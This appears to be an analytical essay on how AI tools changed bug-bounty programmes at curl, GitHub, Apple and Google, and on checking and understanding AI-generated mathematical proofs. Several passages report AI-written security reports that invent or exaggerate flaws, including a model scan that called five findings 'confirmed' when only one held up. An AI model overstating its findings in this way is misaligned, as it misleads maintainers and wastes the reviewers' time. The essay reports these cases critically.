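In 2025, the reports got much worse. Many described flaws that a language model had invented. The less obvious cases were also worse, presumably because AI had misled their authors too. Stenberg ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 to "remove the incentives for submitting made up lies". People had suggested a small fee per report, which would have made careless reporters bear some of the cost. He decided against it because international payments and refunds would create more work, and a fee would deter some people with real findings.

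It isn't clear how much of the problem the money caused. HackerOne, which hosted the programme, compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails. Report numbers at those projects had stayed flat or declined slightly. If payment alone attracted bad reports, they should have had the same problem.

In March, curl went back to HackerOne, this time without paying anything, and the reports changed again. Almost every report now used AI, but most were very good (Stenberg, *High-Quality Chaos*, 2026).

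| Period | Number of reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | baseline | above 15% |
| 2025 | more than double | below 5% |
| From March 2026 | about double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

When someone asked what curl had done to cause this, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Ending the bounty may have helped, since he had noticed reports drop sharply in February. But developers from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same surge of good reports, which curl's decision can't explain.

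Better reports meant more work, though Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, called it "a better load to suffer under". In April, Stenberg counted one report every 20 hours, or about 440 a year. If 15% of them are real, the team has to deal with about 66 vulnerabilities a year. At half that volume and a confirmation rate below 5%, as in 2025, there would be fewer than 11. For each one, somebody has to write a patch, work out when the bug entered the code and publish an advisory, and then security teams around the world have to update their software.

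The curl team refused all vulnerability reports in July so that its members could rest. Customers with paid support contracts kept their normal service, so a worried company could have bought one, but Stenberg says none did. He concluded that commercial users weren't worried, but they may also have expected the team to keep protecting them for free. Apple has shipped curl with every version of macOS for 25 years and has never sponsored the project or bought support.

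Since 26 October 2026, reporters must post flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub, where curl keeps its code, and use the private channel only for high and critical ones. Over 90% of reports in recent years fell below high severity. Stenberg admits that public reporting gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the lesser flaws, but it also lets outsiders help assess a report and look for gaps in the fix. Many already did this after each release by running AI models on the newly published fixes to find similar mistakes.

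### GitHub, Apple and Google

GitHub restructured its own bounty on 27 July. GitHub (2026) explained that the programme faced "an increasing queue" and that it wanted to reduce "the noise so we can focus on the signal". It cut public payments and created a permanent invite-only tier with higher ones:

| Severity | Public programme | Invite-only programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
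| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub previously paid members of the public $20,000 to $30,000 or more for a critical flaw, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). To qualify for the upper tier, a researcher needs one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Until they have an established record, people can submit only a few reports, up to four at first.

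The same high-severity flaw is therefore worth four times as much from a researcher GitHub already trusts. If a report came with a perfect certificate, the researcher's record would be irrelevant. GitHub evidently doesn't expect reports to be that easy to check, so it uses reputation to decide where its engineers spend their time.

In June, Apple limited how many security reports one researcher can have open at once, a change that became public in August. Researchers who reach the limit have to wait 30 days or ask for a higher one. Apple blamed "the growing volume of AI-generated security submissions" in a statement to the Financial Times, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. In its bounty guidelines, Apple complains of reports written by a language model and not validated by a person, and warns that investigating them can delay work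 on serious flaws.

The cap can also delay serious reports. *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (MacRumors, 2026) reports that the cap came to light because Apple had blocked submissions from Bynario, a seven-person start-up that had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 macOS bugs in three weeks. Bynario's findings included a chain of flaws that might give an attacker full control of a Mac. Apple began reviewing the findings after the newspaper took up the story.

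Google went furthest. On 1 October, it stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source bug bounty, which covers projects such as the programming language Go. Google attributed the decision to a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It still accepts reports about supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with the software before it reaches users, and still pays for security improvements through its Patch Rewards Program. It has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 but hasn't said when it will accept product flaw reports again. The Hacker News points out that Google gave no figures and didn't specify whether AI had produced the submissions, although the news coverage blamed AI.

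### Would requiring a proof of concept help?

An obvious remedy is to accept only reports that include a working proof of concept, which a reviewer can run. Stenberg asks reporters for one because the curl team otherwise has to write it.

A bug report to the curl project shows how well this can work. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported curl's worst flaw in a long time, a memory error that, in rare conditions, lets a malicious server run its own code on the victim's machine. The report included a complete software environment for reproducing the attack, and the curl team confirmed the flaw within hours. The team then moved the next release two weeks earlier.

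But GitHub, Apple and Google were already asking for proof when they tightened their programmes. GitHub had announced in May that it would treat a report as incomplete unless it included a working proof of concept that demonstrated real harm. Google had asked for a "buildable proof of concept" in its 2025 rules. In March 2026, Google started to demand stronger evidence in some cases, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). Seven months later, most automated submissions were still invalid.

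This shows that a written requirement doesn't filter reports by itself, because people can ignore it and somebody has to open each report to find out whether they did. The requirement saves much more work if a program enforces it. Apple comes closest to this with its Target Flags, markers in its operating systems that a researcher can capture only by gaining a particular kind of control, such as the ability to run code. Apple can verify a captured flag automatically, and it confirms the reward before fixing the flaw. It will even process a report with a captured flag from someone it has suspended for sending bad reports. Apple thus rewards researchers for making their claims easy to check, but the flags cover only some kinds of flaw.

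A strict rule can also exclude real flaws, since a memory error may deserve a fix even if nobody has yet turned it into an attack. A researcher who expects $250 for a minor flaw has little reason to spend days proving that it is dangerous.

Running an exploit also doesn't settle whether the behaviour is a flaw. In May, Stenberg received a scan of curl by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, his team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others described limitations that curl's documentation already explains, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. Stenberg also sees many AI-written reports in which an odd combination of options does trigger something unexpected, but no real application would use that combination.

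The flaws in such reports tend to be exaggerated more often than invented. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg classed five of 45 findings from another AI tool as vulnerabilities, 36 as ordinary bugs and four as mistaken. People exaggerate too, and he says researchers almost never understate a flaw's severity, as one might expect when severity determines their pay and credit.

### Xint's case against relying on proof

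*Google stopped paying for tails* (Martin, 2026), a post on the blog of the security firm Xint, argues that even if every bug report came with a perfect proof, somebody would still have to fix the flaws. The title refers to colonial Hanoi, where the government paid a bounty on rats in 1902 and accepted the tails as evidence. People cut off the tails and let the rats go on breeding. Martin compares bug reports to the tails. Demanding whole rats would have stopped the fraud, but the city would still have had more rats than it could deal with.

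Suppose a team gets 100 reports a month, 5 of them real. It spends two hours investigating each report and 20 hours fixing each real flaw, or 200 + 100 = 300 hours a month. If every report has to include an exploit that takes six minutes to run, checking takes 10 hours and the total falls to 110. But if AI then helps people find 30 real flaws a month, fixing them takes 600 hours, which better checking can't reduce.

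Martin cites figures from HackerOne for the year to March 2026. Submissions rose by about 76%, and the backlog of confirmed but unfixed flaws grew 21-fold. Teams fixed individual bugs about 80% faster, yet closed 46% fewer per month. Martin says there were too many bugs, but that doesn't quite explain the drop, since a longer queue shouldn't by itself make a faster team finish less. Perhaps sorting the reports took up the time. HackerOne also paused the Internet Bug Bounty, the fund that had paid curl's rewards, because flaws were being found faster than they could be fixed.

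Xint sells security products, so it may gain if companies move their money from outside bug hunters to validation and repair. Still, curl's experience supports the main point, and Stenberg has no such product to sell. The argument is weaker as a case against requiring proof, because Google's stated problem was invalid reports, which proof addresses. An overload of real flaws is also partly good news, because each fix makes the software safer.

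Martin's alternative is to pay for fixes, as Google still does. But patches are harder to certify than exploits, and they could arrive in the same quantities. In a post about its own patch-writing agent, Google acknowledges that many maintainers have received AI-written patches of "net-negative value" after counting review time. Google's March rules accepted a merged patch as one form of proof, but a merged patch is good evidence only because a maintainer has already reviewed it, so maintainers still have to do the checking.

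### Who pays for checking in mathematics and science?

Nobody in mathematics has the job of checking whatever comes in, as a company's security team does. Anthropic had to lend Buzzard a 96-core machine before he could check its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The loan made sense for the company because an independent mathematician's confirmation made the announcement much more valuable. A developer has less reason to help someone check a result that few people have heard of, or one where the outcome of the check might be embarrassing.

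In November 2026, Buzzard wrote on the Xena blog that for many of the theorems OpenAI had released the month before, nobody had systematically carried out the checks he recommends. Anyone could have done so, and he had no reason to think any of the theorems would fail. One person's check would serve every reader, but that person would probably get little credit for confirming what most people already believed.

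Scientists who use coding agents have a similar problem. An agent can write thousands of lines of code in minutes, and Barnes estimates that validating them can take days or weeks. A researcher who skips the validation can publish sooner. Barnes thinks a sceptical reader could reasonably reject a paper that doesn't fully explain how its authors used AI. If enough readers and reviewers did so, authors would have a reason to document and check their work.

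### What AI developers gain

Developers who train models by reinforcement learning need to score a huge number of attempts. If an expert spent ten minutes on each of a million attempts, the scoring would cost $25 million at $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers. With a checker, developers pay only for computing time.

Developers therefore have a financial reason to train on tasks that come with a checker, and this could steer AI research towards questions that have one. The published evidence is indirect. The team behind Faraday described existing agents as heavily trained on well-specified problems, which suggests such a pull. But developers also put money into work without a sound checker, such as DeepSeek's prose proofs and OpenAI's protein designs. These examples don't show how developers divide their effort between the two.

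Publicity is another incentive to look for flaws in curl. Anthropic has scanned its code, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* mentions an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits who spent a week on it in cooperation with OpenAI. The engineer reported 22 issues, and the curl project was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability. After the Mythos scan in May, Stenberg had concluded that the excitement about that model was "primarily marketing". He could judge this because the findings were specific enough to test. The serious flaw that Anthropic reported in September was much better publicity, and Stenberg praised the report warmly.

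A company can also get publicity for results that have no certificate. More than half of OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers came with no Lean code, but the release still made news. Researchers challenged OpenAI for keeping the model behind the papers closed. Keeping a model closed doesn't affect whether a theorem with a faithful and properly checked formal proof is true, but it makes claims about how a system works or how well it performs much harder to check. Outsiders could check AlphaProof's olympiad proofs, for example, but without its code and data they couldn't rerun the training that Google DeepMind credited for the result.

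Releasing such material helps competitors, so companies have a reason to hold it back even when they have nothing to hide. Barnes recommends that scientists prefer coding agents whose model weights are public. Many AI companies store users' chat histories, so researchers who didn't save their prompts could in principle recover them, but only if the company agrees to share them.

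## Is a checked result enough without an explanation?

A proof can give readers reason to believe a theorem, an understanding of why it is true, and ideas they can use elsewhere. A certificate gives them reason to believe the theorem, but not necessarily the understanding or the ideas.

For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n², so 1 + 3 + 5 = 3². Someone who knows only that Lean's kernel has accepted a proof of this can safely believe it for every n, without knowing why it holds. To see why, picture a square with n dots on each side. Making it one dot larger takes n new dots along one side, n along the next and one in the corner. That is 2n + 1, the next odd number, so each odd number adds a layer to the square. The same idea works for cubes. Enlarging a cube of side n − 1 to side n takes

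n³ − (n − 1)³ = 3n² − 3n + 1

small blocks, which gives 1, 7, 19 and so on, and 1 + 7 + 19 = 3³. The theorem about odd numbers wouldn't suggest this to a reader who didn't know the reason for it.

People can still build on a theorem they don't understand. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) points out that with a proof checker, people can split a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and put them back together, confident that each piece is correct. But combining the pieces this way uses only their statements, not the ideas behind them.

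A person can also check a proof without understanding it. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). In 1985, his adviser, Michael Sipser, asked him to read a handwritten proof of Johan Håstad's switching lemma. Fortnow spent many hours on it, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present the details, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He didn't really understand the lemma until years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof.

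The Unique Games Conjecture is a recent case. It implies that for many optimisation problems, it is extremely hard to find approximate answers even slightly better than those a standard method gives. A proof was among OpenAI's 722 papers. The day after their release, Aaronson wrote in *Shtetl-Optimized* that the proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had understood it yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards the conjecture for as long as he had known her, but found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She then studied it with Håstad, other colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture. Within about a month, according to Aaronson, she had given two whiteboard talks on it. Until then, people had good grounds for believing the theorem, but hardly anyone could explain why it was true.

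The mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. Similarly, a software patch can suppress a crash but leave its cause in place.

Fortnow and Bill Gasarch raise a difficulty for this view in "Why read proofs anymore?", a half-joking dialogue on their blog, Computational Complexity. Fortnow says people mostly read proofs to learn techniques for proving new theorems. But someone with a related conjecture could now ask ChatGPT to prove it from the old proof, so a technique can be useful even if no human learns it. The reason Gasarch is left with for reading proofs is personal enlightenment. This only partly weakens Cohn's argument, because that argument is about choosing questions. Fortnow expects AI to propose questions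 soon too, but a person who wants an answer for some purpose still has to recognise which question fits that purpose.

### Friedman's appeal to authority

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, raises a different objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes theorems verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". By his standard, he doesn't *know* that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

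Friedman starts from Descartes, who resolved to accept nothing until he was entirely convinced of it. That is impractical for most worldly matters because the senses can deceive us. Mathematicians can come close, though, because their objects are abstract.

Doubting a claim can also teach you something. Friedman borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis, the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Anyone who tries to refute this by picturing a line that meets the circle three times will soon see why no line can. Friedman also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists every claim until forced to accept it. Lean automates the sceptic's part, so a reader who accepts its verdict hasn't done the doubting and misses what it would have taught them.

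The obvious reply is that Lean's verdict, unlike an expert's judgement, comes from a public procedure that anyone can rerun, so even a stranger with no reputation can expose a mistake. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) makes a related case for formal methods. It argues that informal expert review won't keep up as AI-written arguments go further beyond human ability, and that with formalisation, people still have to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they meant.

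This reply is weaker if nobody reruns the check, as nobody had for many of OpenAI's theorems in November. A reader who hasn't run the check is trusting that someone else ran it properly. Still, this requires less trust than taking an expert's word, because critics can test the claim without the author's cooperation.

Friedman's standard excludes much of what mathematicians have always accepted. Fortnow gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, a famous result in his own field, even though he had seen the authors lecture on it. Sometimes, he says, you have to trust the authors and whoever else has read the paper. But there may be no other readers. Slides by the mathematician Emily Riehl quote the Fields medallist Peter Scholze on a proof of his that, to his knowledge, every study group had stopped short of. A certificate gives much better grounds for belief than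 the assumption that somebody must have read the proof. Even people who study a proof themselves sometimes become convinced of a false one.

So Friedman's argument gives little reason to doubt checked theorems, and he doesn't doubt them himself. It is more persuasive about what readers lose when they never try to refute a claim. The philosophy paper *Epistemic Value of Proof* supports him on this point, arguing that being able to formalise an ordinary proof doesn't explain what makes the proof valuable to people who want to know things. Mathematicians have also never written for a machine-like sceptic. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, the Stanford doctoral student Stepan Nesterov (2026) says he knows of nobody who has even tried to submit an article whose proofs strictly follow David Hilbert's formal definition of a proof.

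### Testing the authors as well as the papers

When people had to find proofs themselves, they usually came to understand them along the way. A contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) observes that a machine-generated proof can pass every verification test and still lack the insight that human work normally produces. Braverman (2026) writes in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that proving a hard theorem also used to settle most questions about its significance. Now that machines can produce valid proofs at scale, he thinks mathematicians have to decide openly what they value. He compares proofs to gold after the invention of alchemy, when an appraiser could reasonably lower the price.

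The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the change to AI, which has made it much easier for someone to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem or the field. The organisers worry about talks whose speakers can't answer basic questions about their own papers. They also worry about the number of submissions, which was about 800 in each of the previous two years.

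Each author may appear on at most five submissions. Authors are no longer anonymous, the organisers post every paper publicly, and each paper needs a video in which at least one author explains it. Authors and reviewers may use language models but must disclose how. The committee calls these policies experiments.

Even with a cap of five papers per author, the public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665 papers. The committee had thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new policies. The cap restrains only unusually prolific authors, and in principle 333 people could have written all 1,665 papers without breaking it. There might have been even more papers without the cap, but the count can't show how many it prevented.

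The video requirement tests understanding more directly. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for a talk of 20 to 30 minutes on the problem, the main results, the intuition behind the proofs and the hardest steps. AI may help with the slides, but a human author must be visible and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper solely because its talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits. A paper with a correct theorem and a valid certificate could therefore be rejected because its author can't explain the result. This rule fits the conference's purpose, which is to help people learn from one another as well as to select true results.

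A video is much weaker evidence that an author understands a paper than a certificate is that a result is true, because reviewers have to judge the video and authors can rehearse it. In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), Fortnow expects the video requirement to confirm that at least one author understands the paper, and to discourage people from generating papers with a few prompts. He also worries that it will hurt authors who aren't native English speakers. FOCS, another leading conference, is still deciding what to do, and its community survey on possible changes to reviewing and the conference format is open until 4 January 2027.

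Hiring committees face a similar problem, because a long list of publications is weaker evidence about a candidate than it used to be. In a statement that Fortnow (2026) quotes in *How Will We Judge?*, a group of theory faculty recommends that committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones. The group also urges departments to test how thoroughly candidates understand those works, for instance in a "chalk talk" or a more mathematical interview.

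The limit of three papers has precedents. Huiberts writes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that British research assessment and the German and Dutch funding agencies already judge people on a small number of publications. But a candidate could submit three excellent papers and understand none of them, so the interview is the more important part of the proposal. AI disclosures and recommendation letters look like poor alternatives. Fortnow expects people to write their disclosures carefully, and perhaps misleadingly, once committees use them to judge candidates. He also says many recommendation letters already seem to be AI-generated.

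### The race for a shorter proof

Mathematicians are also working on the proofs themselves. One of OpenAI's October papers proved that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist, which number theorists had tried to show for decades. Mathematicians use L-functions to study prime numbers. A Landau–Siegel zero would be a real number very close to 1 at which an L-function equals zero, contrary to the expected behaviour of these functions.

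Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that within weeks, mathematicians were posting ever-simpler proofs. Ben Green of Oxford obtained an elegant version through conversations with OpenAI's Astra and wrote that "no human originality is claimed". Others refined it with Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The version by Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, is three pages long. He says he was aiming for more elementary methods, and the proof became shorter as a result.

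Bryce Kerr, who assembled another of the new proofs, generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks an AI to explain the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and goes back with questions when he gets stuck. In effect, he does the sceptic's work that Friedman values, but questions an AI instead of the author. In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) invited people to explore the Landau–Siegel arguments through a related classical problem, using AI to improve human understanding rather than replace it.

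Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that how easy a proof is to understand depends in large part on its size, measured relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems. Suppose a 20-page proof contains the same four-page argument three times. Stating the argument once as a lemma cuts the proof to 12 pages, and if the lemma is already in the library, the proof needs only eight. An AI may leave out such lemmas because it has no trouble repeating the argument.

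A proof's length doesn't fully determine how well it explains a result, because a one-line proof that cites an advanced theorem explains little to someone who doesn't know the theorem. Barreto prefers elementary methods, which address this by making the proof depend on a smaller library of theorems.

Mathematicians often simplified proofs before AI too, and Irit Dinur's later proof of the PCP theorem is a famous example. AI has made this work faster. Fortnow asked Claude for a better account of the Unique Games proof and got one. This led Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, to ask why OpenAI hadn't done the same. Gasarch predicts that people will write enlightening versions of the October proofs, but that it will take time.

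### Why it helps to have both

Gasarch worries less about bugs in Lean than about Lean verifying a different theorem from the one people intended. An explanation can help a reader notice the mismatch. For example, the botched version of Fermat's Last Theorem requires n to be both at least 3 and less than 3. A reader might miss that contradiction in a long formal statement, but an honest explanation of the proof would have to include the fact that it works because no such n exists. Any mathematician would then realise that it can't be a proof of Fermat's theorem. More generally, a surprisingly easy proof of a famous conjecture is a good reason to reread the statement.

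A certificate makes explanations easier to write. An ordinary paper has to both convince and explain, and the details that convince a sceptic often obscure the idea. Training models to write checkable prose involves a similar trade-off, because it makes them somewhat less accurate. If a kernel has already checked the theorem, the author can skip routine steps, use a picture or work through a special case, because a gap in the explanation doesn't put the theorem in doubt.

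The certificate doesn't cover the explanation, so a polished account of a checked theorem can contain a mistake. But if readers who reuse the argument also formalise their own result, Lean will reject the faulty step.
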